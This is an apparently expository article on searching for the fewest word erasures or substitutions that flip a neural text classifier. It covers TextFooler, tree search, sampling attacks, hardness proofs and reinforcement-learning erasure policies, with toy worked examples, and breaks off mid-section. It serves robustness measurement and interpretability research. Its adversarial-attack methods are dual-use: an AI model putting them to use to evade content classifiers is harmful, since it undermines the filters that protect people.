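# Reinforcement learning and tree search for finding the fewest word changes that flip a text classifier

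## The problem of finding the fewest word changes that flip a classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and a small edit to the text can change their output. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier built on the language model BERT labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" was replaced with "spotless", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

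One changed word was enough there, but other texts need two changes, or ten, and finding the smallest number is a hard combinatorial problem. Researchers have tried policies trained by reinforcement learning, Monte Carlo tree search (a method best known from programs that play board games), and greedy, beam and evolutionary searches. In all of these methods, the classifier under test, called the *victim classifier*, stays fixed while the search runs. A *flip* is a change to the text that makes the victim give a different label. The change can be an *erasure*, which deletes a word without replacing it, or a *substitution*, which replaces a word with one from a list of permitted candidates.

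Any flip shows that the label can change, but one reason to find the smallest is to measure robustness. If the smallest flip of a text changes four words, then no permitted change of three words or fewer can alter the label, so four is a fair measure of how stable the classifier is on that text. A search that finds a seven-word flip shows only that the minimum is at most seven, so a weak search that misses smaller flips makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

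A small set of changes that flips a classifier's output also serves as an explanation of that output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine an automated journal editor that rejects a paper and tells its author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use the term contrastive reason for a set of features that changes the output when modified, and they cite extensive earlier work that holds that smaller contrastive reasons are easier for people to interpret.

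Different changes are useful for exposing a classifier's flaws and for explaining its outputs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, point out that adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, are often indistinguishable from the originals to people. Such examples expose a flaw in the classifier but are a poor guide to how it normally reaches its output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased whole words from hotel reviews to find which words a rating depended on.

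### What a classifier outputs and what a searcher can see

A neural classifier computes with numbers, so it first converts words into numbers. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the two usual ways. A bag of words counts how often each vocabulary word occurs and ignores the order. A word embedding gives each word its own vector, a list of perhaps 50 or 300 numbers, and training tends to give words with similar uses nearby vectors. Later layers turn these numbers into one score per label, and a final function, usually the softmax, rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the classifier's confidences, and it chooses the label with the highest one.

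Methods for fooling image classifiers nudge every pixel slightly. They do not carry over directly to text, because moving a word's vector by a small amount generally does not produce the vector of another word. For example, there is generally no word halfway between the vectors for "perfect" and "spotless".

Searchers differ in how much of this machinery they can see. A searcher with full access to the network can compute gradients, which give the rate at which a confidence changes as each vector moves. Lei and colleagues show that the best set of replacements is easy to find if the classifier is replaced by its straight-line approximation at the original text, because every word then contributes separately to the total. But the approximation is only good close to the original text. Lei and colleagues blame the poor results of attacks that rely on the gradient alone on the distance between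 synonyms in the embedding, which can be large, and on the kink in the common ReLU activation function.

A searcher who sees only the classifier's confidences can still measure how far each trial change moves the output. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) scores an altered text as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a higher score means the text is closer to a flip. A searcher who sees only labels has much less information, because every failed attempt returns the same label.

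The unit of search effort is the *query*, one evaluation of the victim classifier on one altered text. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a proxy for running time. Searches often return to a text they have already tried, but a program that stores old outputs needs to evaluate each text only once. Morris and colleagues found that such storage alone made one genetic algorithm five times faster.

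### The formal problem and the four parts of an attack

For erasure, Li and colleagues write the text as a sequence of words e and the label the victim gives it as L(e). They look for a set of words D that solves

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e),

where |D| is the number of words in D and e − D is what remains after their removal. A solution is a *minimum flip*. The reference point here is whatever label the victim first gave, right or wrong. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), which benchmarks defences against word substitution, instead requires a label different from the true one, together with a minimum similarity between the old and new texts. For any text that the victim classified correctly, the two conditions on the label coincide.

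Lei and colleagues number the options for each word, with 0 for leaving it unchanged and 1, 2, 3 and so on for its candidate substitutes. An altered text is then a list of numbers, one per word, and the count of non-zero entries is the number of changed words. They set a limit of m changed words and maximise the classifier's confidence in a target label, rather than minimising the number of changes. With two labels the problems are equivalent, because if m is raised from 1 until the best text within the limit has the other label, that text is a minimum flip.

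Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts:

- a goal function, which determines whether an altered text counts as a success;
- a transformation, which generates the possible changes;
- constraints, which reject changes that distort the text too much;
- a search method, which chooses the changes to try.

TextFooler, the attack that produced "spotless", shows how the four parts fit together. Its goal is to make the classifier give any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with a near neighbour in an embedding adjusted to bring synonyms together. Its constraints require the two words to have the same part of speech and a small embedding distance, and the encodings of the old and new text to be highly similar. Its search is greedy and takes words in order of estimated importance. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021)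 sorts attacks by the same four parts.

The transformation and the constraints together determine the *search space*, the set of all admissible altered texts. A flip is minimum only relative to this set. If more synonyms are allowed, a text that needed three substitutions to flip the same classifier may need only one. Which flip is smallest also depends on whether size is measured by the number of words changed or in another way, such as by distance in the embedding.

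### Counting the altered texts

Trying every combination of changes works for very short texts. If each word in a text of W words can be either kept or erased, there are 2^W − 1 ways to erase at least one word. When each word can instead be kept or replaced with one of T candidates, Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts.

For W = 20 and T = 10, the first formula gives 1,048,575 erasure sets, which a computer making a thousand queries a second could test in about 17 minutes. The second gives 11^20 − 1, or roughly 6.7 × 10^20 altered texts, which would take the same computer about 21 billion years. Testing every erasure set also becomes infeasible for longer texts. The hotel reviews used by Li and colleagues averaged 120 words, and a text of that length has about 1.3 × 10^36 erasure sets.

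A more sensible enumeration tries all single changes first, then all pairs, and so on, and stops at the first flip, which is certain to be a minimum. The 20-word text with ten candidates per word has 200 single substitutions, 19,000 double ones and 1.14 million triple ones, so a minimum flip of two words is easy to find and one of three is manageable. In a 120-word review, however, there are about 191 million ways to erase exactly five words.

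### Hardness results

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. A list of a hundred names has far more possible orders than anyone could try, yet sorting it is trivial. Whether a similar shortcut exists for finding the fewest word changes depends on the classifier.

Barceló and colleagues study a yes-or-no version called MinimumChangeRequired. Given a classifier whose input has n binary components, a specific input and a number k, the task is to decide whether changing at most k components can change the output. For word erasure, component i records whether word i is present.

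A perceptron, the simplest linear classifier, adds up a fixed weight for each feature that is present and compares the sum with a threshold. To test whether k changes can flip the label, one can rank the features by how much each supports the current label, change the top k (leaving out any that do not support it), and evaluate once. If the label stays the same, no other set of k changes can flip it, because none removes more support. Decision trees are also easy. Working up from the leaves, one computes for each node the fewest changes needed to reach a leaf with the other label. This number is 0 for a leaf that has the other label and infinity for a leaf that does not, and a branch adds one if following it requires changing the input.

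Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the basic kind of neural network. An algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the size of the input would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exist for the hardest of these. The proof starts from vertex cover, the task of finding the fewest points in a graph that touch every line. In terms of erasing words, each point stands for a word, and the network is built to change its label exactly when every line has lost at least one of its two words. A network of moderate size can compute any rule of this kind. The sets of erasures that flip the label are then the vertex covers of the graph, so finding the smallest such set also finds the smallest cover.

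The construction needs only a few layers, and Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, list even ensembles of perceptrons among the NP-complete cases, although the problem is easy for a single perceptron. For word substitution, Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best m replacements is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) also concludes that the problem is NP-hard, but does so by treating the attack as selecting the best set under partition constraints.

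A finer analysis by Barceló and colleagues suggests that finding the minimum change that flips a neural network can be hard for long inputs even when that minimum is small, and that the difficulty rises with the number of layers. Vertex cover is easier in this respect, because it can be solved in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, where k is the size of the cover. The result for neural networks rests on less familiar assumptions than P ≠ NP and applies to networks whose weights have limited precision.

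Guaranteeing a flip that is close to the smallest is also hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem of Weng and colleagues for ReLU networks: unless P = NP, any fast algorithm will on some inputs return a change roughly ln n times larger than necessary, where n is the number of neurons. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues rule out a guarantee within any bounded factor, even when every modified feature must take its value from a single reference input. This setting is very close to erasing words, with a blank text as the reference. The problem is this hard because a network can encode an arbitrary logical formula, so deciding whether any flip exists can be as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. An algorithm guaranteed to come within even a factor of a million of the smallest flip would have to decide whether a flip exists.

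All of these are worst-case theorems, and their proofs use unusual classifiers that were not trained on real text such as film reviews. Artelt and colleagues say that hardness does not make heuristic methods useless, and they call for more work on average cases. Some evidence from practice is encouraging. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) report that they could efficiently extract a related type of explanation, with a guaranteed change of output, on benchmarks with tree ensembles and neural networks. Their explanations generally needed no more changes than those of popular competing methods, though this does not show that they were the smallest possible. If P ≠ NP, the theorems do rule out a method that is both fast and certain to find the minimum on every network and every text.

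### A four-word example

A toy classifier illustrates the problem on a text of four words, "great", "superb", "funny" and "slow". The score is 2 if "great", "superb" or both are present, plus 0.75 for "funny", minus 1 for "slow". The label is positive when the score is at least 0. The confidence in "positive" is the logistic function of the score, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 gives 0.5. The full text scores 2 + 0.75 − 1 = 1.75, and there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 ways to erase one or more words.

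| Erased words | Score | Confidence in "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.75 | 0.852 | positive |
| {great}; {superb} | 1.75 | 0.852 | positive |
| {funny}; {great, funny}; {superb, funny} | 1.00 | 0.731 | positive |
| {slow}; {great, slow}; {superb, slow} | 2.75 | 0.940 | positive |
| {funny, slow}; {great, funny, slow}; {superb, funny, slow} | 2.00 | 0.881 | positive |
| {great, superb} | −0.25 | 0.438 | **negative** |
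| {great, superb, funny} | −1.00 | 0.269 | **negative** |
| {great, superb, slow} | 0.75 | 0.679 | positive |
| all four | 0.00 | 0.500 | positive |

Two of the fifteen sets are flips, and {great, superb} is the minimum flip.

Erasing only "great" or only "superb" changes neither the label nor the confidence. Testing words one at a time therefore doesn't reveal that these are the two words that matter. A linear classifier that gives "great" and "superb" 1 point each, and is otherwise the same, also scores 1.75 on the full text and −0.25 with both words erased. But erasing either word alone lowers its score by 1 point, and the ranking shortcut for perceptrons finds the minimum flip immediately.

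Erasing "slow" along with "great" and "superb" raises the score back to 0.75, which undoes the flip. Erasing more words does not always bring a text closer to a flip, and erasing all of them leaves the label positive.

In the terms of optimisation theory, these two features make the value of an erasure set (the amount by which it lowers the score) neither monotone nor submodular. A *monotone* value never falls when a word is added to the set, but adding "slow" to {great, superb} lowers the value from 2 to 1. With a *submodular* value, the gain from adding a given word never grows as the set gets larger, but "superb" gains 0 when added first and 2 when added after "great". Lei and colleagues explain that when both properties hold, a greedy search that always takes the best next change reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of changes. They proved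 submodularity for two simplified kinds of text network.

A real classifier's score need not be monotone or submodular. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives a case with BERT on movie reviews in which a larger set of changes scored worse than a smaller set inside it, and adds that submodularity can fail as well. Monotonicity is in a sense the smaller problem, because Lei and colleagues obtain it by definition. They value a set of positions by the best text reachable through changes at some or all of them, so "slow" can be left unchanged. But computing this value itself requires a search over subsets. The definition also doesn't restore submodularity in the example of "great" and "superb", where replacing the first of the two still gains nothing.

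## Which changes are allowed and what "smallest" then means

The allowed changes affect both how small a label-flipping edit can be and what the flip shows about the classifier. A classifier that changes its label on a garbled sentence has a different weakness from one that changes its label on an accurate paraphrase.

### Erasure and masking

A policy trained to erase words only chooses whether to erase each one. Erasure adds no new word, so there is no replacement whose part of speech or similarity to the original a constraint could check. The damage is usually to grammar, but erasing a word can also reverse a sentence's meaning and leave its grammar intact, as when "not" is removed from "the film is not good".

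Masking replaces a word with a placeholder in the same position. The placeholder can be the unknown token, which stands for any word outside the classifier's vocabulary, the mask token, which marks hidden words during BERT's initial training, or a vector of zeros. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) also considers averaging the output over likely words for the position, and setting the attention mask so that the network ignores the position.

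A placeholder has its own vector, which can affect the score. Suppose the toy classifier subtracts 0.6 for every unknown token. Masking "great" and "funny" then flips the label, with a score of 2 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while erasing them leaves a score of 1.00. In practice the difference can be small. Yoo and colleagues used both kinds of change to rank words for a greedy substitution attack on BERT. With embedding neighbours as substitutes, 33.7% of attacks on Yelp reviews succeeded when they ranked words by deletion and 33.2% when they ranked them by replacement with the unknown token.

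### Where substitutes come from

The simplest source of substitutes is a word embedding, where the candidates for a word are its nearest neighbours. But ordinary training can give "good" and "bad" similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. TextFooler relies on counter-fitting, which adjusts the vectors to push antonyms apart and pull synonyms together.

Replacement words can also come from hand-built dictionaries. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms. HowNet describes words by small units of meaning called sememes, and words that share sememes can replace each other, which tends to give more candidates than WordNet. A masked language model such as BERT predicts which words fit a gap in the sentence. Its suggestions suit the grammar but may not preserve the meaning, since "wonderful" and "terrible" both fit "the film was ___".

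Constraints then rule out some of the candidates. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts constraints into four kinds, which preserve meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, and an untampered appearance. TextFooler and similar attacks set a minimum cosine similarity for word and sentence vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The sentence vectors often come from a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder.

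These choices matter a great deal. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search on BERT classifiers with three combinations of candidates and constraints, and obtained these success rates:

| Source of substitutes | Yelp reviews | Movie reviews | SNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 39.5% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| WordNet | 63.2% | 59.4% | 49.6% |
| HowNet | 93.2% | 78.6% | 87.3% |

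The constraints differed along with the candidates, so the table does not isolate the effect of the dictionary. It does show that a success rate means little without a description of the search space. The replacements that Monte Carlo tree search finds also need to be interpreted with the search space in mind.

### Insertions and misspellings

An insertion leaves every original word in place and adds a new one, usually one that a masked language model suggests for a gap between two words. Without a limit on length, the search space is infinite. The new word can be redundant or add a claim the writer never made. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that a classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology news after "online" was inserted.

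Character edits misspell a word so that the classifier no longer recognises it but a reader can still correct it. If the classifier has a fixed list of whole words, the misspelt word becomes an unknown token, which has much the same effect as masking it. The usual constraint is a limit on edit distance, the fewest single letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Too many misspellings make the text look suspicious, and a spell checker can undo many of them.

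### An attack that mixes the changes

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) combines insertion, removal and substitution in one random process. Each step first draws an action, with probability 0.6 for substitution and 0.2 each for insertion and removal. It then draws a position, favouring words whose deletion most lowers the classifier's raw score for the correct label. For a substitution, the new word is drawn with half the weight on the old word's nearest neighbours in BERT's embedding and half on a masked language model's predictions. For an insertion, it is drawn from the language model alone. Removal needs no new word, so the process would keep proposing the same few shortened texts. To prevent this, it carries out a chosen removal only with probability 1/k, where k is the number of top candidates for a substitution.

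The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a complicated distribution, decides whether to keep each proposed text. Its value here is proportional to

R + λ · Sem,

where R is 1 minus the confidence in the correct label, Sem is the sentence similarity to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The algorithm accepts a new text with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new value to the old, corrected for how likely the process is to propose each text from the other. It therefore sometimes accepts a worse text and can escape a dead end. With K labels, R stops rising once the confidence falls to 1/K, because below that point some other label must have more. From then on, only greater similarity raises the value. At the end, the attack returns the flip with the fewest modified words among those it has visited, and counts every insertion, removal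 or replacement as one.

Ni and colleagues accept a flip only if its similarity to the original exceeds 0.5 and it modifies less than 25% of the words. On news articles, with a small neural network as victim, they varied the mix of actions:

| Actions | Success rate | Share of words modified |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and removal only | 69.1% | 16.3% |
| 40% substitution | 94.1% | 15.1% |
| 60% substitution | 93.1% | 10.3% |
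| Substitution only | 87.0% | 14.3% |

The two mixtures succeeded more often than either extreme, but the shares of modified words are a poor guide to the fewest changes needed to flip a text. They average the sizes of the changes that a random search found, over only the texts it flipped. The two mixtures permit exactly the same changes, so the minimum for each text is the same under both, and the drop from 15.1% to 10.3% between them must come from the search.

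The source of candidates had a similar effect. When only the language model supplied them, the attack succeeded on 81.1% of texts and modified 15.3% of their words. Adding embedding neighbours raised the success rate to 93.1%, reduced the share of modified words to 10.3%, and raised the average sentence similarity from 0.70 to 0.82.

### Four measures of size

The number of changed words is the simplest measure, but once insertions and removals are possible, it needs a rule for what counts as one change. Ni and colleagues count replacing a word as one change, though one could equally count it as two, a removal followed by an insertion.

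The share of changed words is the number of changed words divided by the length of the text. For substitutions in a single text, the two measures rank flips in the same order. Across texts the rankings can differ, because changing one word out of ten changes fewer words but a larger share of the text than changing four out of 120.

Embedding distance measures how far the new words lie from the old ones. If several words change, their distances can be added up, or only the largest can be used. Distance is also defined for points in the embedding space that match no word, and the maximal safe radius includes these points when measuring robustness.

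Sentence similarity compares encodings of the two whole texts. It can detect when two changes clash or cancel out, but it depends on a second neural network, which also makes errors. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 between the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarities and the ratings in a standard benchmark, and 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose.

In the toy classifier, the edit that changes the fewest words can differ from the edit with the smallest total distance. Suppose "great" has the substitute "fine" at distance 0.4, "superb" has "solid" at 0.5, and "funny" has "dire" at 1.5. The classifier adds nothing for "fine" or "solid" and subtracts 1.25 for "dire".

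| Substitutions | Score | Label | Words changed | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great → fine | 1.75 | positive | 1 | 0.4 |
| superb → solid | 1.75 | positive | 1 | 0.5 |
| funny → dire | −0.25 | **negative** | 1 | 1.5 |
| great → fine, superb → solid | −0.25 | **negative** | 2 | 0.9 |

The three remaining combinations are also flips, but each adds changes to a flip already in the table. Replacing "funny" with "dire" is therefore the minimum flip by word count, while the two milder substitutions together have the smallest total distance. If each word's distance were limited to 1, "dire" would be excluded and the minimum flip would have two words.

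The one-word flip is also more doubtful, because a review that says "dire" may really be negative. Minimising the number of changed words favours strong substitutes, and the strongest often change the meaning.

### Whether erasure tests the word or the damage

A classifier trained only on whole sentences can't have learned how to treat broken ones. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue that replacing words with a fixed value such as zero produces sentences outside the training distribution, and explanations based on them are misleading. The flip may come from the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of the word's meaning.

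*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks can stay confident in a prediction after a text has lost most of its words. The study repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same, which is the reverse of searching for a flip. Questions about a passage shrank to 2.3 words on average. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with 0.91 when only "did" remained. People's scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they were given the shortened questions.

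Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a network to become unsure when the evidence disappears. Erasing words can flip the label simply because it damages the text, but a classifier can also keep its label after the relevant words are gone. So even if the smallest flip requires erasing many words, the label may not depend on many words.

The behaviour is partly systematic, however. When Feng and colleagues gave shortened SNLI sentences to a second network with a different design, it chose the same label as the first, out of three, 81.3% of the time. Both networks had presumably learned some of the same patterns from their training data. Further training that rewarded uncertainty on shortened inputs raised the average length of the shortened questions to 5.0 words and people's scores on them to 51.6, without reducing accuracy on normal questions.

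One reply to the objection is that, for a single trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. Hase and colleagues accept this but argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, whereas its output on unfamiliar text also depends on its random starting weights and other training choices. In their clearest example, a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, and the classifier learned nothing about that input from the data.

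The reply therefore works for someone who wants to know how a particular classifier responds to erasure, but less well for someone who wants an explanation of its normal behaviour. To address this, Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each text to the training data, with most of its words removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It doesn't help when the victim classifier is already fixed, and because the copies keep at most half their words, they are not much like the lightly cut texts that small flips produce.

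The objection may matter less for small flips. Kim and colleagues proposed averaging the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions for the missing word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared this with plain deletion as a way to rate each word's importance. They removed the top-rated 10% of words from a set of film reviews and retrained the classifier, reasoning that a better rating should cause a larger loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 74.6% with the ratings from deletion and to 76.2% with those from averaging. This difference was statistically significant, but they found no significant difference when they removed larger shares of words or had BERT fill the gaps.

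Averaging can also hide a word's importance. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in a sentence about hot air balloons, so the average barely differs from the original output, and "hot" seems unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. Filling gaps did help with LIME, an explanation method that removes about half the words at a time, although the results agreed no better with human annotations. These experiments tested importance ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about flips, but they suggest that a flip caused by erasing one or two words is more trustworthy than one caused by erasing half the text.

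### Whether substitution changes the true label

If a substitution changes the text's meaning, the classifier's new label may be correct. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an attack based on a genetic algorithm, reports that human evaluators still classified its altered texts correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), however, concludes that most of the attacks it evaluates often produce unnatural language and do not properly preserve the original label.

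Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as a minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one TextFooler example, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike".

They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people on average agreed that the meaning survived. This required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between words, where TextFooler had used 0.5, and 0.98 between sentences, along with a grammar checker. The success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on movie reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, success on the five datasets rose again to between 53% and 87%.

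The fall probably overstates how many of the original flips were not the classifier's fault, because a word change can alter a text's meaning without altering its correct label. Changing "superb" to "good" weakens the praise but leaves a review positive. Xu and colleagues asked annotators about the label directly, and found that it stayed the same in 69% of TextFooler's altered movie reviews and 80% of its altered news texts. So the classifier was probably at fault in most of the flips, but not in a substantial minority.

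The tightened attack also shows that average sizes can mislead. On movie reviews it changed an average of 11.1% of the words, against 18.9% for the original TextFooler. But stricter constraints can only remove flips, so they cannot make any text's minimum flip smaller. The average probably fell because the search no longer found flips for texts that had needed many changes, so those texts were not counted.

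When the goal is explanation, it matters less if an edit changes the true label. If replacing "funny" with "dire" makes the classifier call a review negative, that is useful to know, and no less so when a person would agree with the new label.

### How often one word is enough

Many of the flips that attacks find change only one word. *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu et al., *Expert Systems*, July 2025) counted these one-word flips for three attacks on BERT. On movie reviews, they made up 49% of TextFooler's successes and 66% of those of CLARE, an attack that fills gaps with a masked language model. On news texts, the shares were 17% for TextFooler and 39% for CLARE. The true shares may be higher, since these searches can miss a one-word flip and return a longer one.

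To measure the weakness directly, Xu and colleagues define κ(w) for each word w in the classifier's vocabulary V. It is the fraction of correctly classified texts that w can flip by replacing a single word at some position. The classifier's robustness to one-word changes is then

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w),

where the sum runs over all words in V. In other words, ρ is the share of text–word pairs for which no position gives a flip.

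Testing every word in every position took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 for the movie classifier. The resulting values of ρ were 90.9% and 83.8%. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, these values mean that roughly 2,700 words can flip an average news text and almost 4,900 can flip an average movie review. These counts include substitutions that produce nonsense or change the true label, because κ and ρ don't measure fluency or similarity.

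Xu and colleagues also developed a faster way to estimate ρ. It masks each position in turn, uses the gradient there to predict the effect of substituting each vocabulary word, and tests the most promising substitutions until a set number fail in a row. Any flips it misses make the estimate of ρ too high, so the classifier seems more robust than it is, as with any weak search.

Their attack tries each of the 50 words with the highest κ at every position in a text and prioritizes flips that are fluent and similar to the original. With a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8, it flipped 93.5% of the movie reviews and 82.7% of the news texts that BERT had classified correctly. Annotators judged that 93% of the altered reviews and 87% of the altered news texts kept their label. If the annotated samples are representative, about 87% of the movie reviews and 72% of the news texts have a one-word flip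 that doesn't change the true label.

The tightened TextFooler had only a 10.6% success rate on movie reviews, also against a BERT classifier, but it permits only close synonyms. Xu and colleagues' attack can put an unrelated word anywhere as long as the sentence as a whole stays similar. So a type of classifier that looks robust to synonyms can still look fragile when unrelated words are allowed.

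A high ρ does not rule out one-word flips either. If every text had exactly one word in 30,000 that could flip it, ρ would exceed 99.99%, yet the smallest flip for every text would still be one word. Xu and colleagues saw a similar result when they retrained BERT on texts with one-word changes. On movie reviews, ρ for the training texts rose from 86.4% to 99.8%, but their attack still flipped 61.8% of the correctly classified test reviews with a single word.

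## Erasing words with a policy trained by reinforcement learning

Trying every vocabulary word in every position is enough to find one-word flips. When a flip takes several words, a long text has far too many sets of words to try them all. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, called a *policy*, to propose which words to erase. The policy outputs a probability of erasure for each word. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, raises or lowers these probabilities according to whether sampled erasures flip the victim classifier's prediction.

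They had started with a simpler method, which erases one word at a time and records the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For example, this showed that one of their classifiers did better on the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" without the word "revelatory". But scores for single words give little information about phrases, so they turned to erasing sets of words.

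### From the victim's vectors to a reward

A text e consists of words w_1 to w_N. While labeling it, the victim produces an internal vector for each word. In a Bi-LSTM, a network that processes the text once in each direction, this vector reflects both the word and its context. The policy takes the vector for w_t as input and outputs the probability of erasing the word (z_t = 1) rather than keeping it (z_t = 0). Drawing z_1, …, z_N from these probabilities determines the set D of erased words. The victim then labels the remaining text, e − D.

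The reward for this trial is

r(e, D) = (1/|D|) · 1(L(e − D) ≠ L(e)),

where |D| is the number of erased words and L is the victim's label. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A one-word flip therefore earns 1, a two-word flip 1/2 and a ten-word flip 1/10, while a trial that leaves the label unchanged earns nothing, however close it came.

A second term favours erasing whole phrases:

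Ω(z) = γ Σ_s Σ_t |z_t − z_(t−1)|.

The outer sum runs over the sentences s of the text and the inner sum over the words t in each sentence. The difference |z_t − z_(t−1)| is 1 where an erased word is next to a kept one and 0 elsewhere, so Ω is γ times the number of switches between keeping and erasing. Li and colleagues took the idea from the group lasso, a statistical method that selects features in groups. The final reward is R(e) = r(e, D) − Ω(z).

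Training maximises the expected reward

J(θ) = E_π[R(e)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and E_π for the average over erasures drawn from the policy π.

This objective is looser than the original problem, which requires a flip and then minimises the number of words erased. The reward lets the policy fail on some reviews in exchange for erasing fewer words on others. Suppose one policy flips 60% of reviews by erasing a single word and fails on the rest, while another flips every review by erasing two words. The first earns 0.6 on average and the second 0.5, so training would favour the first, even though it fails on 40% of reviews.

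The incentive to find smaller flips also weakens as flips get larger. Cutting a flip from n + 1 words to n raises the reward by 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.5 for going from two words to one but only about 0.009 for going from eleven to ten. On a review that needs many erasures, the policy therefore gains almost no reward by leaving out an unnecessary word.

### The gradient

To improve θ, training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. It can't simply differentiate the reward, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. The *likelihood-ratio* method, also known as REINFORCE, gets round this by differentiating the policy's probabilities instead. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average,

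∇J(θ) = E_π[R(e) ∇log π(z_1, …, z_N)],

and a sampled erasure gives an estimate of it. If the sample earned a high reward, the update makes the same choices more probable.

Li and colleagues subtract a baseline b(e) from the reward:

∇J(θ) ≈ ∇log π(z_1, …, z_N) · (R(e) − b(e)).

The baseline b(e) is the reward that another neural network predicts the current policy will earn on text e. A sample therefore becomes more probable only if it earned more reward than predicted. Subtracting b(e) makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible samples add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π zero.

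### The policy on the four-word example

In the toy review of "great", "superb", "funny" and "slow", suppose that the policy starts with an erasure probability of 1/2 for every word and that γ = 0. Each of the 16 possible samples, including the one that erases nothing, then has probability 1/16. Only {great, superb} and {great, superb, funny} are flips, so a sample earns a reward one time in eight. The expected reward is

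(1/16)(1/2 + 1/3) = 5/96 ≈ 0.052.

It is easiest to follow the updates through each word's logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its erasure probability. The logit is 0 when p is 1/2 and rises with p. For a word drawn as z, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to its logit is z − p, which at the start is +1/2 for an erased word and −1/2 for a kept one. Multiplying by the reward gives these updates, without a baseline:

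| Sample | Reward | great | superb | funny | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {great, superb} | 0.500 | +0.250 | +0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| {great, superb, funny} | 0.333 | +0.167 | +0.167 | +0.167 | −0.167 |
| each of the other 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average of all 16 | 0.052 | +0.026 | +0.026 | −0.005 | −0.026 |

Both flips erase "great" and "superb" and keep "slow", so those three words get clear signals. One flip erases "funny" and the other keeps it. If every flip had a reward of 1, the two updates for "funny" would be +0.5 and −0.5 and cancel. Its negative average comes entirely from the 1/|D| scaling, which gives the two-word flip a larger reward than the three-word one. The resulting preference for keeping "funny" is weak, a fifth as strong as the signals for the other words.

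With a baseline of 5/96, the 14 unrewarded samples also produce updates. For example, a sample that erases nothing adds 0.026 to every logit because its reward is slightly below the baseline. The changes due to the baseline cancel over all 16 samples, so the averages in the table stay the same.

The expected reward for any set of probabilities is

J = p_great · p_superb · (1 − p_slow) · (1/2 − p_funny/6).

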